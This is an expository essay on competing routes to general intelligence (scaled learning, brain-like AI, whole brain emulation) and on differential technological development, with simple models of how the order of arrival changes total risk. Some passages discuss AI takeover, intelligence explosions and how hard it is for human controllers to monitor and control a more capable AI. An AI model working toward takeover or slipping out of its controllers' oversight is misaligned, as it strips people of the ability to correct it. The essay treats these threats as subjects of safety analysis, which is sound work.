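# Competing technical routes to general intelligence and what their order of arrival means for safety

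## The main routes to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence is a machine that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one job. Researchers are pursuing several routes to it, where a route is a distinct technical approach, whichever company or country follows it. Most researchers train large neural networks on more and more data. A smaller group wants to work out how the brain learns and run the same kind of algorithm on computers, and a few want to copy individual human brains in enough detail that the copies think. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* framed much of the later debate, wrote in The Conversation that several paths should get there eventually and that nobody knew which would get there first. As of December 2026, the large networks are far ahead, but investors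 are still putting serious money into the alternatives.

### General intelligence, alignment and takeoff

Definitions of general intelligence differ mainly in the standard they use. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls an AI general if it can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives equal weight to ten abilities that psychologists already test in people, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories, but excludes motor skills. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 percent in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced it, so the score is now mostly useful for showing how the test works. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard because human cognition is not really general either, and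 favours definitions based on how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That is a fair point about the word "general", but the human standard still seems more useful for safety, since much depends on when machines can do the work that people now do.

Alignment means getting an AI system to have the aims its makers intend, or aims that are good for people. These can differ, because makers can intend bad things. Safety is a broader idea. The notes to *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), a Brain Inspired podcast interview with a physicist who now works on AI safety, describe safety as the AI not doing something bad and alignment as the AI doing what we want. A system with bad aims but no means of acting on them might be safe for a while without being aligned.

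Takeoff is the period in which machine intelligence goes from about human level to far above it. It could last decades or days. A fast takeoff usually involves AI that improves its own design, then uses that improvement to find the next. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of Bostrom's book, calls a rapid increase of this kind an intelligence explosion. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, warns against confusing takeoff with takeover, in which an AI seizes control; either could happen without the other.

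The speed of a takeoff depends partly on hardware overhang, the computing power that already exists when somebody finds a new method and that lets them scale it up at once. If the first general mind needs a thousand chips in a world that has millions, its makers could have thousands of copies running within days. If it needs more chips than anyone owns, the early versions will be small or slow, and everyone else will have some time to react.

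### Scaled learning

Scaled learning, the route that produced today's language models, means training large neural networks on ever more data and computation. A neural network is in effect a huge mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which the developer first sets at random. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The loss is near zero when $p$ is near 1 and about 6.9 when $p$ is 0.001. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A network that can do a calculation is better at predicting the last line of a worked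 one, so in training it learns a good deal besides grammar.

Developers then use reinforcement learning to turn this predictor into an assistant or an agent. The model attempts a task many times, and a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code runs, scores each attempt. The training program then makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody writes down how the model should solve the task.

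Scaled learning does not fit neatly into older descriptions of the routes to general intelligence. Eth's classification has a category for AI that programmers build from the ground up, devising the algorithms themselves. Bostrom distinguished a mathematical path, on which the builders work everything out from first principles, from a brute-force path, on which massive hardware substitutes for insight. Scaled learning has elements of both, because people design the network and the training procedure and computation finds the rest. Older arguments about AI "from scratch" therefore do not always apply to it.

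This route needs computation and data above all. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies pursuing it. People disagree about whether it is enough by itself. Cahn, in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, describes one camp that would put as much of the economy as possible into scaling, and another that thinks general intelligence is still two or three research breakthroughs away. He argues that data is now the bottleneck because there is only one internet and the labs have used it up. But he is an investor making the case for a company his firm was funding, and reinforcement learning with automatic scoring does supply some new training data.

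### Brain-like AI

Brain-like AI, called neuromorphic AI in older texts, uses the brain's learning algorithms without copying any particular person's brain. In Bostrom's version, researchers might extract enough of the brain's computational principles to program them without getting all the biology right. Language models do not qualify merely because they run on "neural" networks. The science historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

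The third part of Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a system might work. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, starts life producing useless output and learns everything from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate reactions and sends the Learning Subsystem its rewards. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human cortex run vaguely similar learning algorithms but end up with different skills, largely because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human one rewards, say, social status. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who takes up this picture in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, had proposed a related idea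 in 2016, that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

To build a mind this way, researchers would have to find the cortex's learning rule and the layout in which it operates, write both as code, add a steering part with a reward function they choose, and let the system learn. The limiting factor is neuroscience. Eth says brain-like AI requires a conceptual understanding of the brain, whereas emulation requires knowledge of its details.

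The startup Flourish is pursuing this route. Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded it in 2025. Reardon helped create Internet Explorer and later co-founded a neural-interface company that Meta bought. In June 2026 Flourish raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). It plans a laboratory with electron microscopes to study cortical columns, structures of neurons that many researchers think are central to how the cortex processes information. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before that, it wants to run a continually learning model on consumer devices.

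Flourish's founders say they are looking for the brain's "core algorithm" and aim to build a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). The brain uses about 20 watts. Although "neuromorphic" can also refer to brain-inspired hardware, i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI* notes that Flourish works on algorithms and does not develop chips. As of June, the company had shown no working system on the scale of its ambitions, and there may be no single core algorithm to find.

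### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as the original would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that works, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly but will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either contain the memory trace itself or report that it had none.

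Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can in a living brain. After death, they fix the tissue chemically and cut it into sections, often just tens of nanometres thick. Jain and Lichtman (2026) explain in *From Pixels to Minds* that the sections have to be thin so that anyone tracing a nerve fibre can tell it apart from the fibres just above and below it as well as those beside it. Software follows each neuron from the image of one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses, use the recordings to set the values that the map doesn't provide, and run the model in a virtual or robotic body.

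Bostrom thought brain emulation would take very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory. That looks a little optimistic now. Zanichelli and colleagues identify data as the fundamental shortage, because researchers very rarely have records of both the wiring and the activity of the same individual's brain, and nobody can yet reliably infer what a circuit does from its wiring alone. Eth argued that emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes small enough to record inside synapses in living tissue.

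Computing power is less of an obstacle to brain emulation than one might expect, at least for small mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse brain needs about a hundred trillion operations per second, which one high-end graphics chip can deliver. It also needs one to two terabytes of memory, or four to seven such chips at 288 gigabytes each. The estimate does not cover the speed of the links between chips. When they wrote, nobody had a complete mouse connectome or a recording of a whole mouse brain, so the hardware was ahead of the data, which is roughly what a hardware overhang would look like. According to the summary of Bostrom's book, the order in which scanning, modelling and hardware mature affects how much warning people get before emulations arrive.

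Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. One effort is E11 Bio, which develops methods for mapping brains. In 2025, the podcast *Core Memory* ran an interview titled "We Shall Finally Map The Brain".

### Hybrids

Projects do not always keep to one route. Work on emulation will probably produce partial emulations along the way, which are working models of some part or function of the brain rather than a whole person. Bostrom expected the research to lead first to brain-like AI, and then to a distorted, roughly human mind before any faithful copy. Eth places a model of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, somewhere between emulation and brain-like AI.

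Netholabs combines the routes in another way. It records brain activity and behaviour in living creatures and trains large neural networks on the recordings, aiming to build better robots and more efficient AI. It uses the method of scaled learning, but its data come from nervous systems as well as the internet, and it needs high-quality recordings most. By the standard of the diary example, a network that only learned to predict those recordings would be a simulation.

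Flapping Airplanes is harder to classify. The brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded this San Francisco lab with Aidan Smith in late 2025 to build models that learn from far less data. The notes to TechCrunch's interview with them, *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'*, give their goal as a thousandfold gain in data efficiency. In The Mainstream's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M to rethink how AI models learn*, Smith stresses how differently the brain learns from a network trained by gradient descent. Yet the founders seem to treat the brain more as proof that learning from little data is possible than as a design to copy. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that they have also been writing their own software to get more out of Nvidia's chips. That sort of work could speed up scaled learning as easily as replace it.

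The lab has no product. It raised $180 million in January 2026, at a reported valuation of $1.5 billion, and another $1 billion in October. Index Ventures and Lux Capital led the October round. The company announced the amount raised in October, but the $6 billion valuation comes from Bloomberg's reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026).

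### Races between routes and races between companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are following the same route, scaled learning, when they compete to release the better language model. Whichever company wins, scaled learning is the first route to reach general intelligence. The same would be true of two states building rival data centres.

Conversely, the leading route could change while the same company keeps a stake in it. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and its venture arm, GV, has invested in both Flourish and Flapping Airplanes. In *Better Wings*, GV justifies its stake in Flapping Airplanes by attacking "scale orthodoxy", the belief that more power, computation and data simply add up to more intelligence, though scaling is also a large part of Google DeepMind's work. If brain-like AI overtook language models, Alphabet would still own part of the winner, although a venture stake would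 not give it control and it would much rather win with its own models.

The difference between who arrives first and which route arrives first matters to anyone who wants to influence the outcome. A rule that held back one company but not its closest rival would change who arrives first but might not change the order of the routes. A cut in funding for brain mapping would slow emulation no matter who was attempting it.

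### Why the route matters for safety

Two equally capable machines could pose different problems depending on how they were made, partly because their aims could come from different sources. A language model picks up its tendencies from human writing and then from whatever its training rewarded, and nobody specifies them directly. In a brain-like system, programmers write the reward function. Byrnes expects them to include a curiosity drive, because learning would probably stall without one, and perhaps a drive that no animal has, such as increasing a company's bank balance. He does not expect them to include the instincts behind human sympathy and guilt unless somebody works out how those instincts operate and persuades developers to add them. An emulation would have the aims, good or bad, of the person whose brain it copies, altered by any errors in the copying.

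The routes also differ in how well people can inspect the result. The owner of any program can read every number in it, but people can learn very little from a list of billions of weights. The reward function of a brain-like system might be short and legible while the part that learns stays opaque. Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with mice, which have an innate circuit that detects a dark, expanding shape overhead and makes them run. He argues that evolution could not have attached that reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a bird. A programmer who wanted to reward honesty would face much the same problem. An emulation's wiring would be at least as tangled, but Eth points out that psychology and psychiatry already offer ways of examining the resulting mind.

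The routes also differ in how fast AI capabilities could grow. Eth expects the brain's messy architecture to limit how quickly anyone could improve an emulation's intelligence, while AI built from the ground up would not have this limit. But an emulation can run faster without becoming more intelligent. Eth cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about a thousand times faster than people. For brain-like AI, a lot depends on hardware overhang. If Flourish met its target with a system that drew 50 watts, a 100-megawatt data centre could power two million copies. How soon anyone could run that many would depend on whether the algorithm worked well on the chips already installed there or needed new ones.

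## Differential technological development

If some routes to general intelligence are safer than others, people who worry about AI have a reason to want the safer ones to arrive first. The general idea is called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones to change the order in which they arrive. Bostrom's first examples came mostly from nanotechnology and biotechnology, and much of the evidence on whether the idea works comes from weapons, energy and medicine.

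### Bostrom's definitions

Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, were the first to try differential technological development. They spread knowledge of siege defence, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or equally permanent ruin. He defined it as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics, and wanted to delay biological weapons as much as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack, because a technology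 is very hard to contain again once many people share it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that it matters whether, when, by whom and in what context a technology is developed. *Differential technological development*, an online introduction consisting largely of Bostrom quotations, sets this passage beside the definition in his 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. By then, the definition referred to "development" instead of "implementation", and it singled out technologies that raise existential risk and those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies. The change of wording matters in practice because a laboratory can develop a technology that nobody ever deploys.

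The order of the routes to superintelligence has been part of the idea of differential technological development from the beginning. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the wait for defences against nanotechnology. Getting nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading, his word for brain emulation, then nanotechnology might be worth having early because it would make uploading much easier.

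### The argument for working on the order

The argument has four steps:

1. As long as people keep doing science and engineering, somebody will probably develop every important and useful technology eventually.
2. People can still influence how soon each technology arrives, and so the order.
3. The order affects the total risk.
4. People who want to reduce the risk should therefore put effort into the order.

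Bostrom calls the claim about eventual development the technological completion conjecture. It covers important basic capabilities, such as flight, and not every possible device. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so nobody will build most of them. His examples of completion include Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, designed in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991.

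Such examples are weaker evidence than they look, because people remember the old ideas that somebody eventually built and forget the others. The unilateralist's curse seems a better reason to believe the conjecture. It arises when any one of many people can act alone in a way that affects everyone. Suppose twenty laboratories independently judge whether to release a harmful technology, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent.

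Scientists sometimes argue that cutting research funds is futile because somebody else will eventually do the work. Bostrom notes that they almost never use this argument against increasing their funds. One explanation is self-serving bias, but he also gives a more respectable one. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to its inventors and their country and a larger harm to everybody. If the harm will come whatever they do, even fairly altruistic people may decide to take the benefit. Bostrom answers the futility argument by pointing out that even if a technology will eventually be developed, its date of arrival can change. A funder who delays a dangerous technique by ten years makes a difference if other people use that time to prepare.

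It is fairly easy to find cases where the order would have mattered. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to begin long sea voyages before they invented vaccines, and the opposite order could have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. In a simple hypothetical case, a weapon carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until a defence exists. The total risk is about 18 percent if the defence takes twenty years and a little under 10 percent if it takes ten. The benefit is much smaller if a good defence never arrives.

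Bans are still an option. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of them. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. He suspects that public opposition to nuclear power made some kinds of nuclear technology too expensive to develop, which stopped or greatly delayed them despite their commercial potential. That seems right. Even an imperfect ban can delay a technology, so bans belong among the methods for changing the order in which technologies arrive.

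### Differential progress, defensive acceleration and slowing everything

Bostrom seems to have meant only tools and techniques by "technology". An essay for Convergence Analysis distinguishes his idea from two broader ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing insight of any kind that reduces risk over insight that increases it. They wanted researchers to solve certain problems in decision theory and the theory of value before anyone built a powerful AI. "Differential progress" also includes changes in institutions and attitudes, such as the spread of democracy, if those reduce risk. A faster brain scanner would be technological development, a better account of what aims to give an AI would be intellectual progress, and a working treaty on AI would be progress in the broadest sense.

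Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. Like Bostrom, he thinks the direction of technology matters, but he focuses mostly on building defences, preferably ones that people can use without relying on a central authority. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, compares this strategy to a chess engine that wins by not making mistakes. The strategy suits epidemics and cyberattacks fairly well. It gives less guidance on choosing between routes to general intelligence, because it is hard to say which machine would be the defence.

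Slowing technology as a whole is a different policy, and it could even raise the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a hazard rate $\delta$, the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time. The chance that civilisation survives indefinitely is

$$S_\infty = e^{-\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt}$$

where the integral is the cumulative risk. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, $A$, one can add up the same risk over technology levels instead of dates:

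$$\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress. Faster progress makes the right-hand side smaller, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary speed-up makes no difference. The two economists add that richer societies will pay more for safety, which strengthens the case for speed. The case is weaker if each new technology carries a one-off risk, such as that of a single dangerous experiment, because faster progress then only makes the same risks come sooner.

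The result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the hazard is $\delta_t = A_t x_t$, where $A_t = (1+t)^k$ is technology and $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$ falls as protective tools and policies improve, at a rate that does not depend on technology. With $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the cumulative risk is 2 and civilisation has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. With $k = \tfrac{3}{2}$, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero. Faster technology is fatal here because protection does not speed up with it, which is the situation Bostrom wanted to avoid.

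*Differential technological development* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who doubts that the general speed of technological progress matters much in the long run. He writes that replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century more enjoyable, but all the same things would then have happened a hundred years sooner.

### When the approach is workable

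In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues name two requirements for the approach. People must be able to anticipate a technology's effects, or at least identify them as they appear, and they must be able to change its timing relative to other technologies. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible and treats the approach as a source of policy options that still need broader scrutiny. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea but keeps both requirements.

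Sandberg, one of the five authors, sorts protective technologies by how they work. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself, a defensive technology reduces the harm without modifying it, and a substitute provides the same benefit with less risk. His example of a safety technology is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from using a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these in the 1960s, but the military resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features often fail when engineers add them late, so the order of development matters even within a single project.

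Sandbrink and colleagues' main example is low-emission energy, a substitute for fossil fuels. Solar panels were once far too expensive to compete. Governments and companies kept investing, and the price of a panel fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90 percent, so early buyers of expensive panels helped make later ones cheap. Sandbrink and colleagues also think the approach can be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. Solar power is a good example, since it became cheap long after coal had spread around the world.

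But solar power was a fairly easy case, because its supporters could point to damage that was already happening and nobody had to stop using electricity. Even so, *The low-carbon risk society* lists twelve ways in which solar energy reduces some risks while creating or moving others, and does the same for electric vehicles and for refitting buildings to save energy.

### Foreseeing the effects

Inventors have a poor record of predicting what their inventions will do. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. When X-rays were new, people panicked about men seeing through women's clothes but gave little thought to burns or cancer. Even correct foresight does not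 always help. Alexander Fleming warned that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics, but doctors still overprescribed the drugs for many years.

Sandberg thinks people can sometimes foresee a technology's dangers, especially when it improves in small steps or spreads slowly, or when the danger comes from one of its defining features. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports part of this, finding that societies have managed risks better where they understood the causes, even when the technology was new.

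General intelligence does not fit these conditions very well. Sandberg expects the approach to work worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict, and a machine that can do almost any mental work is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. He still thinks that a method for making powerful AI safe should clearly arrive before powerful AI does. One can accept this without knowing much else about what the machines will do, but ranking the routes takes more foresight because it requires comparing several kinds of machine that nobody has built.

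### Steering

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can most easily influence a technology while it is young, when they know least about its effects. If they wait until they understand it better, companies, customers and governments may already depend on it, making it harder to change.

None of the bans Sandberg examines worked perfectly, but his history suggests that bans work best when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce the rules. An international ban on blinding laser weapons took effect in 1998, before any army had used them on the battlefield, and it has largely held. Few governments seem to want such weapons. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s mostly failed because people could easily copy the code.

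Control over a bottleneck can delay a technology's development. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and he thinks a rival might need well over a decade to match it. Delay is much harder when many independent groups can make progress. Sandbrink's team make this point in a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, and suggest that international organisations may have the most leverage over technologies that affect global power. But states find it hard to cooperate on these technologies, which *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) attributes to uncertainty about new technologies and to how material capacities are distributed among states.

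Speeding up protective technology requires less agreement than slowing down dangerous technology. If ten funders each have a one-in-five chance of backing a good vaccine project, the chance that at least one will do so is about 89 percent. The unilateralist's curse rests on the same arithmetic, which here makes a good project more likely to be funded. The essay for Convergence Analysis adds that new funding usually provokes less resistance than a ban or a funding cut.

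Markets already supply some of this protection. Nielsen describes a "safety loop" in which customers notice harm and companies respond. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three of them crashed in its first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. The loop works badly when the harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on people who never bought the product. Extra money for protection will probably achieve more in those cases than in airline safety, where companies already have strong reasons to spend.

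Some people who favour faster progress support speeding up protective technologies but object to slowing down risky ones. They argue that most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so the aim should be to have them safely, regardless of how hard they would be to ban. X-rays and aircraft became safer while people kept using them.

 

That argument is persuasive if protections can be developed in time. Otherwise, somebody has to choose between waiting and taking the risk, and a single disaster could be so large that there would be no chance to learn from it.

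### Technologies that both protect and endanger

Differential technological development means, in short, "build defences before weapons", but people often disagree about which technologies are which. Nielsen gives five examples: missile shields, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. A missile shield, which looks purely defensive, could make a country less afraid to strike first because it would block most of the enemy's retaliation. The enemy, knowing this, might act rashly before the shield was ready. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with intelligent machines, or might give companies and governments a way to influence people's thoughts. Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call these interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive.

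Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies that reduce risk includes surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default. They also differ on superintelligence. Nielsen objects that it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he suspects few people would now call work on it protective. But he is gradually coming to think it may be essential for developing other protections, which unsettles him.

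A protective technology can also move the danger elsewhere. *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of large cars, which protect their occupants at the expense of people in smaller cars. *Notes on risk compensation* models how an AI laboratory responds when outsiders do more safety work. The laboratory may do less of its own, or build something riskier than it otherwise would, so the net effect is unclear. Some alignment research may also have made AI more capable, as Nielsen and others have argued.

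One reply is Sandberg's observation that people disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good overall. This holds for seat belts and for screening synthetic DNA orders, but less clearly for the missile shield. Nielsen's own, more cautious response is to have independent people with different views assess each line of work and keep reassessing it as circumstances change. That would not settle every dispute, but it would stop funders from assuming that a defensive technology will always remain defensive.

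### Rival routes to the same end

Emulation and scaled learning are both ways to build a machine that can do what people do. If emulation is the safer of the two, it is a substitute for scaled learning, as solar power is for fossil fuels. A vaccine instead protects people from a biological weapon, and a country with good vaccines is better off whether or not anybody releases the disease. Emulation does not provide this kind of protection against scaled learning.

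A substitute reduces risk only to the extent that people use it in place of the dangerous technology. Solar power can replace coal gradually, and each coal plant that closes reduces the damage a little. With general intelligence, a single unsafe system might be enough for a catastrophe, especially in a fast takeoff, so a safer route that arrived second, or that won most but not all of the market, might achieve very little. Arriving first would help more, but only if it made people less eager to finish the other routes or better prepared for them. It could also make people more eager, by proving that general intelligence is possible and profitable.

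Rival routes also share many inputs, including chips, software and trained researchers. Money for one kind of AI can therefore easily help another, whereas solar subsidies did little to improve coal plants. Suppose a grant brings a safer route forward by $a$ years and a more dangerous one forward by $b$ years. The safer route's lead changes by $a - b$ years. If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 2, the safer route gains three years on its rival, but everyone has two years less to prepare for the dangerous one. If $b$ is larger than $a$, the dangerous route gains on the safer one. Work towards brain emulation may carry this risk, because it can also help people build brain-like AI.

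Slowing a route has similar side effects. A limit on advanced chips intended to slow scaled learning would also hold back anyone who needed those chips to run an emulation. Bostrom's exception for nanotechnology has the same problem. Machines that build with atomic precision would make it easier to scan a brain, but they would presumably also make better chips for every other route.

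## How the order of arrival changes total risk

Comparing one order of arrival with another means adding up the dangers along each route. Building a new kind of mind is dangerous, but so is waiting, because wars, pandemics and other disasters that a well-made superintelligence might have prevented can happen in the meantime. A route that looks safe at first can still be the worse choice if it leads to another dangerous transition later.

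### Step risk and state risk

Bostrom calls the danger of remaining in some condition a state risk and the danger of a transition a step risk. State risk builds up with time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid of a certain size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk does not build up with time, and Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate is a state risk, while the single dangerous experiment that would weaken their case for speed is a step risk.

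State risk is a reason to hurry, while step risk is a reason to wait, but only if people use the time to make the step safer. In 2014, Bostrom thought the state risk was fairly low, so a ten-year delay would add little state risk and might allow a lot of useful preparation.

Suppose $h$ is the state risk per year and $p_T$ is the step risk of launching superintelligence after waiting $T$ years. The chance of surviving both is

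$$e^{-hT}(1-p_T)$$

Waiting lowers the first factor and, if safety research is going well, raises the second. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to stop waiting is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the state risk, $h$. The best wait therefore depends heavily on $h$. In an invented example where the step risk starts at 20 percent and shrinks by about a twentieth each year, the best wait is about 46 years if the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, and less than four years if it is 1 percent.

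The answer also depends on whose survival counts. Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, who risk dying of ageing or disease while they wait. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. On those figures, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 percent. If the risk falls over time, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. His calculation leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. Most arguments about the order of the routes concern the survival of civilisation, which ageing does not threaten.

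Even so, the state risk may be higher than Bostrom thought in 2014. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on his book, describes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Nobody has seen any sign of another civilisation among the roughly $10^{22}$ stars we can detect, so some obstacle, known as the Great Filter, must almost always stop life from spreading through space. If the filter is still ahead of us, it is probably not runaway AI, because such an AI would itself spread and become visible. Other disasters would then deserve more worry, especially those that could happen before AI arrives. This argument is a weak basis for policy, because the filter may well be behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins, and an AI could also destroy its makers without spreading through space.

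### One transition or two

Supporters and critics of emulation mostly agree that reaching it first has a disadvantage, which is that the world would probably face a second transition later. Somebody could still build a more powerful AI, free of the limits of the brain's architecture. Going straight to that AI would require only one transition. People might still make emulations afterwards, but if the transition had gone well, they would have a superintelligence to help them do it safely. Bostrom wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology for the same reason.

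Anna Salamon presented an early version of the two-transition argument at a 2011 conference. It was joint work with Carl Shulman, according to MIRI (2014), the research institute where both worked at the time. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon says that emulation is not a stable state, because if human researchers can design a general AI, emulated researchers can design one faster. She lists four outcomes that could last: totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one and human extinction. She thinks passing through emulation probably makes the good outcome more likely.

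Let $e$ be the risk of the emulation transition and $r$ the risk of the later one. The total risk is

$$e + (1-e)\,r$$

because the world faces the later transition only if it survives the earlier one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $e$ is 2 percent and that going straight to the more powerful AI carries a risk of 20 percent. If the later transition is just as dangerous as going straight there, the total is 21.6 percent, so emulation has made things slightly worse. If emulations bring $r$ below about 18.4 percent, emulation first is safer. With $r$ at 10 percent, the total is 11.8 percent. When $e$ is this small, even a modest improvement in the second transition is enough, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to expect one.

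### Why the second transition might be milder

By the time of the second transition, many of the people in charge might be emulations. They could be numerous and think quickly, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over us. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, suggests that this would make it easier to monitor AI systems that are less like people. In her conference talk, Salamon cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Faster computers give biological researchers less time to notice what an experimental program is doing, but emulations would speed up along with the computers, so the program would seem to them to run no faster than before.

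The gap in ability between an AI and its controllers might also be smaller. *Superintelligence 27* gives Bostrom's view that an AI is probably easier to control when its controllers are not too different from it cognitively. If developers had found ways to make emulations smarter than any human, the gap would narrow further.

The leading project might also have more time. Salamon says the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with a four-year lead had emulations that thought a thousand times faster than people, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time before the next project caught up. It could use some of that time to work on safety without losing the race.

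That calculation depends heavily on speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that an early emulation would need about 20,000 high-end graphics chips, cost $40,000 an hour and run at most about five times faster than a person. At that speed, a four-year lead gives 20 years of thinking time. It also estimates that 1 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run only about 50 emulations. That is far too few for a civilisation of fast minds, but 50 excellent researchers working for 20 subjective years could still achieve something.

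Hanson's estimate of a thousandfold speed-up, which Eth uses, is for a world where emulations already do most of the work. That estimate and the memo's could both be right at different times. The memo's figures seem more relevant if the more powerful AI arrives soon after the first emulation, while Hanson's may be more relevant if it arrives decades later.

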